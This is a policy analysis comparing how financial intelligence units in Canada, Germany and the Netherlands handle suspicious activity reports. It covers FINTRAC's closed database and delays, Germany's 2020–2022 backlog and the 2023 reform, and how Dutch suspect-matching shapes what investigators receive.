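On 1 July 2026 the reporting law began to cover estate agents, lawyers, accountants, conveyancers and dealers in precious metals and stones. In its corporate plan, AUSTRAC (2025) expected the number of businesses it regulates to rise from over 19,000 to over 100,000. It also expects more SARs and cash reports as a result.

The number of SARs will probably rise far less than the number of businesses covered by the law. Solicitors and estate agents filed about 0.36 per cent of British SARs in 2024–25. The same share in Australia would be about 1,600 a year, less than two days' intake at the current rate, though accountants and jewellers would add more. Many businesses already covered report nothing. According to MLex's *Australia flags low suspicious transaction reporting in wealth sector* (2026), 98 per cent of wealth management businesses filed no SAR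 in 2025, and three businesses filed more than two-thirds of the sector's total.

The cost of compliance does not depend on how much a business reports. The government estimates that a business with a turnover below A$200,000 will pay A$4,460 to set up and then A$6,020 a year, which is at least 3 per cent of its turnover. AUSTRAC says its ready-made compliance kits should cut the initial cost to about A$1,300 and lower the annual cost. Thousands of small firms will still pay for checks and training and may never file a SAR. Supporters can reply that the customer checks themselves deter launderers, an effect that a count of reports would not measure.

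Whom the new reports describe may matter more than how many there are. A lawyer may know why a client set up a company, while the bank sees only the company's payments. Australian lawyers can still withhold information covered by legal privilege, and the 2024 act lets them mention a SAR to a client in good faith to dissuade the client from committing an offence. But they report directly to AUSTRAC, whose partner agencies can search for the client's name the next day. In Belgium, the head of the bar association checks a lawyer's report before the FIU receives it.

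## What happens when police are kept out of the database, as in Canada?

Canadian police cannot search the reports that banks and other businesses file. Canada's FIU, the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), sends out only the disclosures that its analysts prepare. This system is much closer to the buffer that the IMF and World Bank described than the American or Australian system is. The system is also slow. Chouiekh (2026), in *Auditor general finds persistent weaknesses at Canada’s money laundering watchdog*, reports that when police or security agencies raised a concern, FINTRAC took an average of 112 days to deliver its intelligence.

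### What the law lets FINTRAC send

FINTRAC works under the Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act. It acts at arm's length from the police and every other agency that receives its disclosures, and reports to the Minister of Finance, according to FINTRAC's *Quarterly financial report for the quarter ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The separation is meant to keep the system consistent with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Canadian courts have not adopted the American rule that customers give up this protection when they deal with a bank, so defendants could challenge the whole system if police could read compulsory reports without a warrant.

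Under the act, FINTRAC must disclose information that it suspects, on reasonable grounds, to be relevant to a case of money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion, and may not disclose it otherwise. The tax authority receives a disclosure only if the information also appears relevant to a tax offence.

Police still receive disclosures about many kinds of crime when disclosures are tied to money laundering, because most crimes committed for profit produce money to launder. In the year to March 2025, a quarter of disclosures related to fraud and a fifth to drugs, according to FINTRAC's *2024–25 Annual Report*. Crimes against persons, many of them human trafficking, accounted for 16 per cent, and tax evasion for 12 per cent.

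The act also limits disclosures to a fixed list of information, including names, addresses, account numbers, and the dates and amounts of transactions. FINTRAC may also include the bank's reasons for filing a SAR if it considers them relevant. Anyone who discloses or uses the information improperly faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to C$500,000.

Police who want more than the list allows need a court order. In a laundering or terrorist-financing case, the Attorney General can ask a judge to order FINTRAC to release its file, but must show reasonable grounds to believe, not merely suspect, that someone committed the offence or benefited from it. Police can also use a disclosure to apply for a search warrant or an order against the bank, whose records can then serve as evidence.

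FINTRAC may send disclosures only to agencies named in the law, and legislators have added to the list. After recent amendments, it began sending them to the foreign ministry, the fisheries and environment departments and the banking regulator. These four received only 50 of the 6,236 disclosure packages it sent in 2024–25. Slovenia's parliament similarly widened its FIU's remit.

### How police prompt a disclosure

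In Canada, the florist's bank would file a SAR (called a suspicious transaction report there) about the cash deposits. It would also file a threshold report about the wire abroad, because businesses must report international transfers of C$10,000 or more. A detective looking into the car dealer could not look up either report, but could send FINTRAC a "voluntary information record" with the dealer's name and telephone number and an account of the suspected crime. An analyst would search for the number, find the florist and apply the legal test. If the case met the test, the detective would receive the names, accounts and transactions, and could ask a judge for the bank's records.

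Police cannot order FINTRAC to reply to such a record. But the record makes the test easier to pass, because information about a suspect is more obviously relevant when police are already investigating. If no detective had written in, police would have learned of the florist only if an analyst had picked out the case.

FINTRAC made 2,730 separate disclosures in 2024–25, a record. It often sends the same disclosure to several agencies, which is how it arrived at 6,236 packages. Its figures show where the disclosures came from:

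| What prompted the disclosure | Disclosures | People and businesses named | Reports included | Reports per disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from police or security agencies | 1,771 | 6,283 | 424,431 | 240 |
| FINTRAC's own analysis | 622 | 1,036 | 11,956 | 19 |
| A request from a foreign FIU | 169 | 556 | 70,595 | 418 |
| Information supplied by a foreign FIU | 168 | 743 | 4,498 | 27 |
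| Total | 2,730 | 8,618 | 511,480 | 187 |

Domestic agencies prompted 65 per cent of the disclosures. FINTRAC's own analysis led to 23 per cent, but these contained only 2.3 per cent of the reports that left the database. Most of what FINTRAC releases therefore concerns cases police were already working on. The number of reports is a poor guide to value, though, because a short file on an unknown trafficker may be worth more than a long one on a known suspect. American tax investigators also use FinCEN's data mainly to look up people they already suspect, but a Canadian detective has to ask an analyst and wait for the answer.

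Having to ask FINTRAC for information probably makes police seek it less often, as seems to happen with American police forces that lack direct access to their country's database. FINTRAC received 2,268 voluntary information records in all of 2024–25, some of them from members of the public. American tax investigators run more than six times that many searches in one working day. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because one record can name several suspects and an analyst may run dozens of searches to answer it.

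### How FINTRAC finds people police don't know about

Up to 55 per cent of the disclosures that FINTRAC made on its own initiative came from five partnerships with banks and police. The largest is Project Protect, which the bank BMO has led since 2016 and which looks for payments linked to human trafficking. FINTRAC published a list of warning signs, banks reported customers who matched them, and analysts then had SARs that they could recognise as signs of trafficking. The project produced 223 unprompted disclosures in 2024–25. Four other partnerships, which deal with romance fraud and scams against grandparents, online child abuse, the wildlife trade and laundering in British Columbia, produced another 116. (The true share may be slightly lower than 55 per cent, because FINTRAC seems to count a few disclosures under more than one project.)

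FINTRAC therefore finds unknown suspects most readily when it has first told banks what to look for. In 2021, FINTRAC consulted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, on a second list of trafficking signs, so police can influence what banks find suspicious even without access to the database. But FINTRAC published these lists, so banks' customers and their lawyers can read them, whereas, according to House Judiciary Committee staff, the FBI gave American banks its search criteria privately.

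FINTRAC's work can be valuable. In a 2025 trafficking case, police in Halton, near Toronto, said its information had revealed that the two suspects were exploiting several women. FINTRAC contributed to 206 large investigations in 2024–25, but it does not say how many would have succeeded without its help.

### 96 per cent of 146 forms

In 2024–25, 96 per cent of the feedback FINTRAC received described its intelligence as actionable. FINTRAC calls this "a clear and significant measure" of its effectiveness, but the figure comes from only 146 feedback forms. If each form concerned a different disclosure, police gave an opinion on about one disclosure in nineteen. The share of all disclosures that were actionable could then be anywhere between 5 per cent and nearly 100 per cent.

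The feedback forms are also a biased sample. A detective who used a disclosure to make an arrest has more reason to fill one in than a detective who never opened the file or received it after the suspect had left the country. Most recipients had also asked for the information. FINTRAC counts a disclosure as actionable even if it only corroborated what investigators already knew. Because the forms cover only disclosures FINTRAC made, they cannot show which cases it missed.

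### The criticism in 2004 and 2022

The complaint that disclosures seldom start new cases is almost as old as FINTRAC. Four years after Canada made reporting compulsory in 2000, the Auditor General of Canada (2004) found that FINTRAC's intelligence rarely prompted new criminal investigations, largely because the closed list was then so short that police learned very little from disclosures. A detective with a full caseload is unlikely to open another case because of names, account numbers and amounts if the FIU may not explain why they look criminal. The auditors also criticised FINTRAC for disclosing too few cases of tax evasion, and found little information on whether the programme worked. Parliament lengthened the closed list in 2006.

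In 2022 the Cullen Commission, a public inquiry into money laundering in British Columbia, noted that FINTRAC received about 31 million reports in 2019–20 but made about 2,000 disclosures. The commission concluded that police in the province could not rely on FINTRAC for timely and useful intelligence, and recommended that British Columbia set up its own unit to gather intelligence on money laundering and investigate it.

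The 31 million reports include every type, and most were threshold reports on international transfers and large amounts of cash. Some press accounts have wrongly described them all as reports of suspicious transactions, but FINTRAC received only 560,858 SARs even in 2022–23.

The federal side's best reply is that a single disclosure can contain many reports. In 2024–25, FINTRAC received 65.1 million reports, including 633,882 SARs, and made one disclosure for about every 24,000 reports, or one for every 232 SARs. But its disclosures contained 511,480 reports, equal to about 0.8 per cent of the year's intake. Of the three figures, this is the closest to the share of reports passed on, but it is imperfect because analysts also use reports from earlier years and may include the same report in several disclosures.

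By the Cullen Commission's measure, FINTRAC has become more selective since 2019–20, when it made one disclosure for about every 15,000 reports. The change mostly reflects a rise in reports of transfers, from 27.3 million in 2022–23 to 61.2 million in 2024–25. Over the same two years, reports of large cash transactions fell from 8.0 million to 2.9 million. Canadians are unlikely to have cut their large cash dealings by almost two-thirds so quickly. FINTRAC had introduced new forms that let businesses combine transactions in one report, which may explain part of the fall. Because the ratio can change with the design of a form, it is not a good measure of an FIU's skill.

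A low ratio is also unsurprising when most reports have nothing to do with suspicion. People wire more than C$10,000 abroad to buy houses, pay suppliers and support children at university, and police have no use for most of those records. The commission's finding that the intelligence was often late or unhelpful is a more serious criticism, and the Auditor General has since produced figures on both points.

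### The 2026 audit

The Auditor General's second audit of FINTRAC, published on 29 October 2026, covered January 2023 to February 2026. The headline in the Auditor General of Canada's *media room* was "Weak oversight and slow financial intelligence limited FINTRAC's effectiveness". Besides the 112-day average, the auditors found that half of the recipients they surveyed said the intelligence arrived too late to be useful. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, warned that such delays could keep authorities from freezing assets, stopping transactions or identifying suspects in time.

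The Canadian Press' *Financial intelligence watchdog plagued by delays, auditor general finds* (2026) describes the same finding as intelligence arriving too late "half the time". That is a different measure from half of recipients complaining of lateness, since a recipient may complain after one late disclosure or after many. On either reading, late intelligence is common.

Only 35 per cent of those surveyed said that the intelligence FINTRAC sent on its own initiative led to new investigations most or all of the time. The survey recorded recipients' impressions, so this figure is not the share of disclosures that led to an investigation. The answers still suggest that the problem from 2004 persists, even though the list of what FINTRAC may disclose has grown.

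The survey and the 96 per cent in FINTRAC's feedback could both be accurate, though they are hard to reconcile. A disclosure may contain good leads but arrive after the money has gone. The auditors also sought opinions, while FINTRAC mostly heard from people who chose to send a form.

FINTRAC replied that it had improved its process and analytical tools to reduce the wait in cases that are not urgent. It also cited the FATF's new evaluation of Canada, which found that 40 per cent of urgent cases led to a disclosure within 10 days and the other 60 per cent within 11 to 30 days. Chouiekh notes that FINTRAC gave no updated average for all cases. If FINTRAC answers urgent requests within a month, other requests must take longer than the overall average of 112 days. For example, if a quarter of cases were urgent and each took the full 30 days, the rest would average about 139 days.

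It is uncertain how much of this delay comes from the closed design. FINTRAC staff must handle every request, so any shortage of analysts or computing power delays police, who have no other way to see the reports. But the Canadian statute doesn't require an answer to take 112 days, and a closed unit with enough staff and good software could reply much sooner.

FINTRAC did not have good software. In 2022 the federal government gave it C$29.6 million over five years for a new platform, and C$2.6 million a year after that. By February 2026 FINTRAC had spent C$13.3 million and was still struggling with outdated technology. A cyber incident in March 2024, during the audited period, also forced it to take some systems offline, and restoring them took several months. The audit is therefore good evidence that this closed unit was slow, but weaker evidence that all closed units must be slow.

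Faster disclosures would also achieve little if police had no time to use them. The FATF (2026) sent evaluators to Canada in November 2025. In their report, they credited the country with progress but said it could do more to investigate and prosecute complex laundering, according to the Canadian Press' *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (2026). The RCMP received 2,316 disclosure packages in 2024–25, more than any other recipient, and in March 2026 the Auditor General found that it had not recruited enough officers to meet its operational needs. Some of the disclosures that led nowhere may have been good ones that police had no time to pursue.

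Canada received about 1,500 SARs per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024–25. The figures for the United States, Australia and Britain, where outside investigators can search most reports, were between roughly 1,250 and 1,650. There is therefore no obvious sign that keeping police out makes banks more willing to report, though a comparison this crude could hide an effect.

### What FINTRAC holds and how well it guards it

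A closed database limits who reads a report, but the bank has still given its customer's data to FINTRAC. FINTRAC is the only federal agency whose own law requires the Privacy Commissioner to review its privacy protections every two years. The first review, in 2009, found that FINTRAC held information that businesses should never have sent, such as reports on transactions that were below the reporting threshold and gave no reasonable grounds for suspicion.

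In its second audit, in 2013, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found sound security controls but limited progress on five of its ten earlier recommendations. FINTRAC was still keeping reports it had no right to hold. Both audits urged it to screen reports before they entered the database, so that it could find and destroy such information as early as possible. The Office was still referring to that advice in its third review, in 2017.

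Screening, like filtering, is difficult because someone has to read the SARs. Software can easily reject a cash report for C$6,000, but a person has to judge whether a bank's suspicion was reasonable, and FINTRAC now receives more than 1,700 SARs a day. An FIU without enough staff to read all its reports will therefore also keep some that it should have destroyed. The people named in them usually cannot object, because they may not know the reports exist and may have no right to see them.

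The reviews also leave gaps. The 2017 review did not examine what FINTRAC disclosed to the police, the intelligence service and its other partners, so it could not show whether those disclosures had met the legal test. The law calls for a review every two years, but the office did not complete its fifth until 2024–25, about sixteen years after the first.

The fifth review of FINTRAC by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada focused on systems and safeguards. It led to nine new recommendations, all of which FINTRAC accepted. It also acknowledged progress on two older problems, including FINTRAC's handling of terrorist property reports that did not meet the conditions for reporting. The Office did not assess how FINTRAC recovered from the March 2024 cyber incident, but said the incident showed the importance of security. It called for regular security assessments, including tests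 in which specialists try to break in, and a framework of controls for FINTRAC's growing use of cloud services and artificial intelligence.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no evidence that anyone removed information during the incident, but a single database of every large transfer and every bank's suspicions is an attractive target whether or not police can search it. Closing it to police removes thousands of accounts that an intruder could hijack or an officer could misuse, but the risks from FINTRAC's own staff and systems remain.

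### Penalties, new money and a planned agency

FINTRAC also supervises the businesses that report to it, and recent changes have strengthened this role most. In 2024–25 it issued 23 penalties totalling just over C$25 million, its highest number in one year. The Canadian Press' *Financial transactions watchdog steps up action against money service businesses* (2026) reports that in 2025–26 FINTRAC imposed penalties totalling more than C$198 million on nine money service businesses, such as currency exchanges and cryptocurrency dealers, and cancelled the registrations of 82, up from 12 the year before. Penalties this large may also encourage businesses to file needless reports, which would add to the analysts' queue.

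Most of the extra money has also gone to supervision. FINTRAC's available funds for 2026–27 were C$128.3 million at the end of June 2026, C$28.2 million more than a year earlier. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase was for supervision, which the supervised businesses pay for through an annual levy. The government has some reason to favour supervision, because in September 2026 the FATF lowered its rating of how Canada supervises financial institutions. But the new inspectors will not shorten the time police wait for answers to their requests.

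In October 2025 the federal government announced plans for a separate Financial Crimes Agency to investigate complex cases such as large-scale laundering. More specialist investigators could ease the shortage on the police side, but they would probably also send FINTRAC more requests. Unless Parliament also gave them access to the database, they would have to wait for FINTRAC's analysts, as the police do.

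## What happens when the unit must choose which reports to forward, as in Germany and the Netherlands?

German and Dutch investigators depend on how well their FIU sorts the reports it receives. Each unit forwards the reports that seem worth pursuing and keeps the rest in its database. Germany is the more instructive case because it moved its unit out of the police in 2017. In 2022 the new unit admitted that it had left a huge number of reports unfinished, some since January 2020.

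### Germany moves its unit to customs

Until 2017 Germany's FIU was part of the Federal Criminal Police Office. Banks sent each SAR (*Verdachtsmeldung*) both to that office and to police or prosecutors in the state concerned, so local investigators saw every report, whatever the federal unit did with it. A law of June 2017 placed the unit in the customs administration, under the finance ministry, and made it the only recipient. By design, police then received only what the unit sent them. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der risikobasierten Arbeitsweise der Zentralstelle für Finanztransaktionsuntersuchungen* (2023), a government bill to reform the unit, describes filtering as central to the unit's work.

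The number of SARs then grew quickly. The police unit had received about 40,000 in 2016. Its successor received 114,915 in 2019, according to *Neue Behörden, alte Probleme*, a critique of German anti-laundering law, and about 337,000 in 2022. Most of the growth came in 2021, when the total rose from roughly 145,000 the year before to 290,000, as calculated from the number of cryptocurrency SARs and their share of the total in FIU Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2024*. In March 2021 Germany widened the offence of money laundering to cover the proceeds of any crime, which gave banks more to report and probably explains much of the jump.

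The German finance ministry's *FIU 2022* (2023) shows that Germany's unit passed on about 51,700 SARs in 2022, a pass-on rate of 15 per cent. The figures for later years instead count the analysis reports that the unit sends to police and other authorities, each of which can combine several SARs. These figures come from PwC Plus' *FIU-Jahresbericht 2023*, the unit itself and PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), an analysis of the newest annual report.

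| Year | SARs received | Analysis reports sent | Analysis reports per 100 SARs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 337,000 | about 38,000 | 11 |
| 2023 | 322,590 | about 82,000 | 25 |
| 2024 | 265,708 | 87,731 | 33 |
| 2025 | 374,693 | 67,024 | 18 |

In 2022 an analysis report covered about 1.4 SARs on average. If that ratio still held, the pass-on rate was about 45 per cent in 2024 and 24 per cent in 2025. The share of SARs that concern crime is unlikely to have tripled and then halved within three years, so most of the change in the pass-on rate must come from how strictly the unit filters and from its work on old reports.

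### How 289,823 reports went unfinished

From early 2020 the unit concentrated on the SARs it thought most likely to concern money laundering or terrorist financing. Software checked each new SAR against INPOL, the federal police database, and several customs databases, and an analyst looked at any match. Analysts manually marked the SARs they considered relevant with a risk profile and were then supposed to examine these more closely. The others stayed in an "information pool", where software kept comparing them with new information. A SAR about the florist, who has no police record, would probably have gone into the pool. It could still have come to light if a later report had contained the same telephone number.

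The system broke down after the first sort. Between January 2020 and September 2022, analysts marked 100,963 SARs as relevant, but nobody then analyzed them more closely, according to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *100.000 unbearbeitete Geldwäsche-Verdachtsmeldungen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) und FATF-Deutschlandprüfung* (2023), a written answer to parliament. None of these were urgent or about terrorism. The unit had judged another 424,694 not relevant, and it later found 188,860 more whose status was unclear. The opposition Christian Democrats added the 188,860 to the 100,963, for a total of 289,823, in questions printed with the Bundesregierung's *Unbeantwortete und weitere offene Fragen zu Missständen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*. That was about four in ten of the SARs received in that period, if the published percentages are a fair guide to the number received.

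The finance ministry did not notice the backlog for more than two years. In September 2021 Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, told a parliamentary committee that the backlog problem was "solved". In February 2022 the head of the unit told the same committee that there were no backlogs, and later explained that he had meant unrecorded faxes. The unit informed the ministry of the backlog on 26 August 2022, at first mentioning about 45,000 SARs. The public learned of it in October.

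The ministry defended itself by citing the unit's operational independence. German law lets the ministry check whether the unit's analysis is legal, but not whether its choices are sensible. The ministry also maintained that it had seen no sign of trouble in the unit's regular figures on completed work, according to a document from the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament. This defence is incomplete. Once the ministry knew of the backlog, it ordered the unit to clear it because the law requires prompt processing. It could have asked for a count of unfinished SARs on the same ground in 2020, without telling anyone which cases to pursue.

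International evaluators missed the backlog too, and their grades took no account of it. The FATF's team finished its visit in November 2021, and the FATF published its evaluation one day before the unit informed the ministry. According to a summary published by the German Bundestag, the FATF did criticise the unit for lacking modern methods of analysis that met investigators' needs, and described its system for setting priorities as a keyword search.

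In December 2022 the unit set up a task force with up to 120 extra staff from elsewhere in customs. It first re-sorted the 100,963 SARs and decided that only 39,781 needed further analysis. The other 61 per cent went into the pool, although analysts had earlier marked all of them as relevant. Either the first sort had marked far too many reports as relevant, or the second was too strict because managers wanted to clear the backlog. Of the full 289,823, the unit selected 58,288 for closer analysis.

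Time was also short because the unit must delete any SAR that it has not passed on within three years. The oldest SARs in the backlog were due for deletion in January 2023, a month after the task force started. By then the unit had deleted about 207,000 reports and other items under its deletion rules, so nobody can now check whether it was right to hold them back.

### The Osnabrück investigation

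Meanwhile, prosecutors in Osnabrück had been investigating whether the unit's staff committed a crime by holding back reports or forwarding them too late. In September 2021, shortly before a federal election in which Scholz was running for chancellor, they searched the finance and justice ministries in Berlin for correspondence with the unit. A court later ruled one of the searches unlawful, and in May 2023 the prosecutors dropped the case.

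Any office that filters reports needs to know whether its staff could be prosecuted for holding one back. German prosecutors must in principle pursue every offence they learn of, and an official who deliberately prevents a prosecution can go to prison. But a research paper by the Deutscher Bundestag explains that the more serious version of this offence, which covers officials, applies only to those whose job is to take part in criminal proceedings. The finance ministry argued that the unit's staff are not such officials, because the unit is an administrative body and a SAR is a regulatory notice, not a criminal complaint. Thomas Liebel of the customs officers' union made the same argument at a Bundestag hearing.

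If a SAR were a criminal complaint, an analyst who set it aside would be deciding not to prosecute, which is a prosecutor's job. If it is only a notice, setting it aside is ordinary triage. Treating SARs as notices fits better with the low standard of suspicion that banks apply, and a unit that receives 337,000 SARs a year could hardly work if each one were a criminal complaint. But the investigation left staff unsure whether they could filter reports at all without risking prosecution. The government gave this uncertainty as one reason for changing the law.

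### The 2023 reform

The government's bill stated that the unit would take a risk-based approach. It also narrowed the unit's task to finding money laundering, the crimes connected with it and terrorist financing, so analysts would no longer look for every other offence a SAR might reveal. Software could sort the reports, but an official would still have to approve each transfer to the police. The bill banned self-learning systems that judge on their own how dangerous a person is. The unit would set its filtering criteria after consulting police, prosecutors and the intelligence services, and could keep the details secret.

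State governments objected to the bill through the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents them. Bundesregierung (2023) contains their objections and the federal government's reply. The bill required the unit to consider administrative economy, which the Bundesrat took to mean that the unit would discard SARs below a certain value. This was the prosecutors' main worry, because a SAR about a few thousand euros can be the first sign of a large network, and they argued that only they can recognise such a lead. Their argument has some force, because the unit's analysts do not know what is in every state's case files. But prosecutors could recognise these leads only by reading all the small reports, and that work would have to be funded. The federal government refused to remove the clause.

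The Bundesrat also complained that a SAR could go into the pool without any employee having looked at it. Police would be able to search the pool for offences they already knew about, but not browse it for new ones. The unit had set up an automated search for police and the domestic intelligence service in 2022, and its use has grown as agencies have connected to it. So Germany now combines forwarding with some direct access.

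A third complaint concerned urgent reports. A bank that reports a payment before making it must normally wait three days, and may then go ahead unless the unit or a prosecutor forbids it. According to the finance ministry, in the first nine months of 2022 the unit sent only five such reports late. But a report that reaches a prosecutor on the third day counts as on time, and the Bundesrat said no prosecutor could realistically examine it in time to stop the payment.

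The law was in force by December 2023, when the unit first set the criteria for its automated filter. It reviewed them with its partner agencies in May 2024. The unit and the banking regulator had also begun telling banks which kinds of transaction they need not report, and the unit attributes the fall in SARs in 2023 and 2024 to this advice. Takáts's model of over-reporting suggests that banks would welcome such advice, because they could skip a report without fearing a fine.

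The fall reversed in 2025, when the unit received 41 per cent more SARs than the year before but sent 24 per cent fewer analysis reports. Online-only banks and similar firms filed 108,158 SARs, or 29 per cent of the total. The unit attributes the drop in its own output to a focus on complex, high-risk cases. It stopped payments worth about €752 million in 106 cases, up from 50 cases the year before. But one case accounted for €585 million, and 55 of the 106 orders followed tips from abroad.

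Germany has better figures than most countries on what happens to forwarded reports, because prosecutors must tell the unit how each case ends. In 2025 they sent 41,743 such notices. Of these, 1,669, or 4 per cent, concerned an indictment, a judgment or another court decision, and nearly all the rest were about cases the prosecutors had dropped. The unit says its information often helps in a separate investigation of the underlying crime, which is true but hard to measure. PayTechLaw points out that the annual report contains no solid data on how much the unit's analysis contributes to successful cases. The 4 per cent is therefore a low estimate of precision, but it still suggests that most of the reports the unit forwards take up prosecutors' time without leading to a charge.

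### Was the move to blame?

The backlog alone isn't evidence against putting an FIU outside the police, because the move coincided with many other changes. A police unit would have received just as many SARs, since they resulted from banks' monitoring and the wider definition of money laundering.

Staffing and management explain much of the backlog. In January 2023 the ministry expected up to 120 temporary staff to clear it by the spring. Four months of their work is about 40 person-years, which some 15 additional employees could have done between January 2020 and September 2022. This estimate is rough because it rests on a plan, and the backlog later proved larger. But even three times as many additional employees would have been few for a unit that had 576 permanent staff by the end of 2024. The unit also failed to notice for more than two years that SARs marked as relevant were not being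 processed further, which could happen in any organisation.

The move did make some things worse. The new unit had serious computer problems at first. A project to replace its systems, which included better automatic links to other agencies' data, began in 2019 and was still out to tender in January 2023. The unit could already search the federal police database, but a unit inside the police would probably have had easier access to the state forces' case files, where detectives record most local suspects.

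The most harmful change, though, was that state investigators stopped getting their own copy of every SAR. With those copies, a backlog at the federal office would have done much less harm. After 2017, if customs didn't read a SAR, no one did. With 337,000 SARs a year, the state police might have built up backlogs of their own, but a detective could at least have searched them. The legislature could have moved the unit to customs and kept the second copy, so this harm came from closing the database, not from moving the unit.

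The unit is still part of customs. The 2023 bill mentioned a plan to move it to a new authority for fighting financial crime, but *Mehr Gerechtigkeit durch die Stärkung der Zollverwaltung* (2026), a draft law from June 2026, describes it as part of the customs administration.

### Unusual and suspicious transactions in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, businesses report "unusual" transactions to the FIU, which decides which of them are "suspicious". Only the suspicious ones go to investigators.

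There are two kinds of indicator for an unusual transaction. Objective indicators are fixed thresholds, such as a credit card payment above €15,000, so reports made under them are threshold reports. The subjective indicator applies when a business suspects a link to money laundering, a related crime or terrorist financing. Reports made under it are much the same as SARs elsewhere, although they call the transaction "unusual" rather than "suspicious".

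FIU-the Netherlands received just over 3 million unusual transactions in 2025 and declared 92,043 suspicious, according to its *2025 Annual review* (2026). It therefore passed on about 3 per cent. Transactions reported on suspicion made up 40 per cent of those received and about 87 per cent of those declared suspicious, so the unit passed on nearly 7 per cent of them, compared with about 0.7 per cent of those reported under a fixed threshold. Bank employees' judgment evidently helps to identify suspicious transactions, even though the unit sets aside more than nine in ten of those that employees report.

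The rate is lower still because about half of the transactions had neither a sender nor a recipient in the Netherlands. For example, a Dutch payment company may have to report a payment it handles from a German customer to an Italian online shop. The Dutch unit shares such reports with its Italian and German counterparts, but Dutch police have little use for them.

The total also depends on instructions from regulators. The number of transactions reported by credit card companies rose from 10,771 in 2023 to more than 420,000 in 2024 because the Dutch central bank had told the companies to report all fraud, including past cases. It fell to about 191,000 in 2025. A German SAR covers about eight or nine transactions on average, while the Dutch unit counts each transaction separately, so comparing their pass-on rates directly would make the Dutch unit look far stricter than it is. In 2025, reports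 to the German unit covered 3.2 million transactions, and reports to the Dutch unit covered just over 3 million.

A healthcare case shows how the second stage should work. Three banks reported several dozen transactions by two care companies, mainly because of the number of cash withdrawals. The unit's analysts found that one suspect had a long criminal record, that the companies reported suspiciously low labour costs, and that a liquidator had already established that two people involved had committed fraud. They sent the file to the labour inspectorate, which arrested several people on suspicion of laundering more than €1 million.

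### Why matching favours people the police already know

Most Dutch files begin instead when the unit compares its database with the names of people investigators have registered as suspects. The unit then sends the investigators any transactions it finds.

| Origin of the file, 2025 | Suspicious transactions | Files | Transactions per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a registered suspect | 47,047 | 12,143 | 4 |
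| The unit's own investigations | 37,545 | 2,537 | 15 |
| Requests from investigators | 7,451 | 388 | 19 |
| Total | 92,043 | 15,068 | 6 |

Matches produced 81 per cent of the files and 51 per cent of the suspicious transactions. Five in six files came from either matches or investigators' requests, and so concerned cases that investigators were already working on. The pattern is similar in Canada, where police and security agencies prompt most disclosures.

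Matching reports against registered suspects biases what investigators receive towards people the police already suspect. Suppose that 1,000 reported transactions concern crime, and that 200 of them involve registered suspects. Matching finds all 200. If analysts find one in ten of the other 800, investigators receive 80 more. Registered suspects then account for 71 per cent of the criminal transactions that investigators receive, but only 20 per cent of those that banks reported. In the main example, matching would find the car dealer's transactions as soon as the police registered the dealer as a suspect. Investigators would receive the florist's only if an analyst noticed the shared telephone number.

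Matching also makes the label "suspicious" depend on who made the payment, so an ordinary payment can receive it while a very odd one stays "unusual" because nobody has registered the customer. If police look harder at some groups or neighbourhoods than at others, the forwarded transactions will be skewed in the same way. A study of who launders money that relies on these files will partly reflect whom the police investigate.

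Matching is still useful because it takes little work per file and can reveal assets and business partners that the investigators had missed. It also lets the unit answer the question detectives ask most often without letting them search the database themselves. But it could crowd out the search for new suspects, or hide a slowdown in that search. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of suspicious transactions from the unit's own investigations fell by 39 per cent, while the number from matches fell by 12 per cent. The unit says that such output always fluctuates, and that it had also lost experienced investigators and had to train new ones.

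The unit's own investigations can identify people the police had not noticed. In 2025 it examined a fraud in which criminals posed as staff of a cryptocurrency exchange, and found losses four times the first estimate of about €500,000. A report from a cryptocurrency exchange led to the arrest of a man suspected of sending bitcoin to terrorist groups. Projects on drug trafficking and corruption around ports and Schiphol airport produced 89 files and led to several criminal investigations.

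Half of the files from the unit's own investigations went to the national police and 43 per cent to the FIOD, the tax and financial investigation service. These agencies decide whether to pursue a file according to their own priorities. The successes show that some files were valuable, but not what share of the 15,068 produced results. In Germany, prosecutors' notices at least allow a rough estimate of that share.

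### What each system loses

Germany's filter is most likely to miss small reports about unknown people and, since 2023, reports about crimes with no clear link to money laundering. The Bundesrat doubted that anyone can tell which crimes have such a link, because the proceeds of any crime can now be laundered. The Dutch system is also weak on unknown people, but a large share of its output does not depend on analysts' judgment, so matching could continue to supply police with files even if the unit lost half its analysts. When German analysts fell behind, they left SARs untouched even after marking them as relevant.

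Speed is harder to compare because the Dutch figures count files and transactions, not days. In principle, a match can reach an investigator as soon as a name appears on both lists. In Germany, an urgent SAR should take at most three days, but some SARs in the backlog had waited nearly three years.

The backlog could have given Germany a rare measure of how many useful reports its unit had failed to forward. The unit reviewed 289,823 unfinished SARs and knows how many it then sent to the police. Members of parliament asked for that number, but the government declined to publish it. The number of analysis reports more than doubled in 2023, although fewer SARs came in. This could be because many of the old SARs were worth forwarding, or because the unit got better at filtering new ones.

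Germany's reform bill contains a more lasting test, requiring the unit to check its filter regularly, partly with a random selection of reports. The Bundesrat wanted a stronger rule, modelled on tax law, under which officials would fully examine enough randomly chosen cases. If those cases included SARs that the filter had rejected, the results would help estimate how many it had rejected wrongly. But the unit may keep details of the filter secret, and according to PayTechLaw, the unit's latest annual report does not discuss structural misjudgements or delays.

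The unit's report for 2024 describes a miss that it later corrected. In February 2024 a bank filed a SAR about a customer whom prosecutors were already investigating for tax evasion, among other things. The unit had nothing to add to what the prosecutors knew, so it did not pass the SAR on. In July a tax office sent the unit an anonymous tip with chat logs about a cryptocurrency scheme. Analysts then linked more than a dozen old SARs to the same group of people, which was possible only because the unit had not yet deleted them. They also traced 44 bank accounts to the main suspect and discovered that several states were separately investigating cases they did not know were connected.

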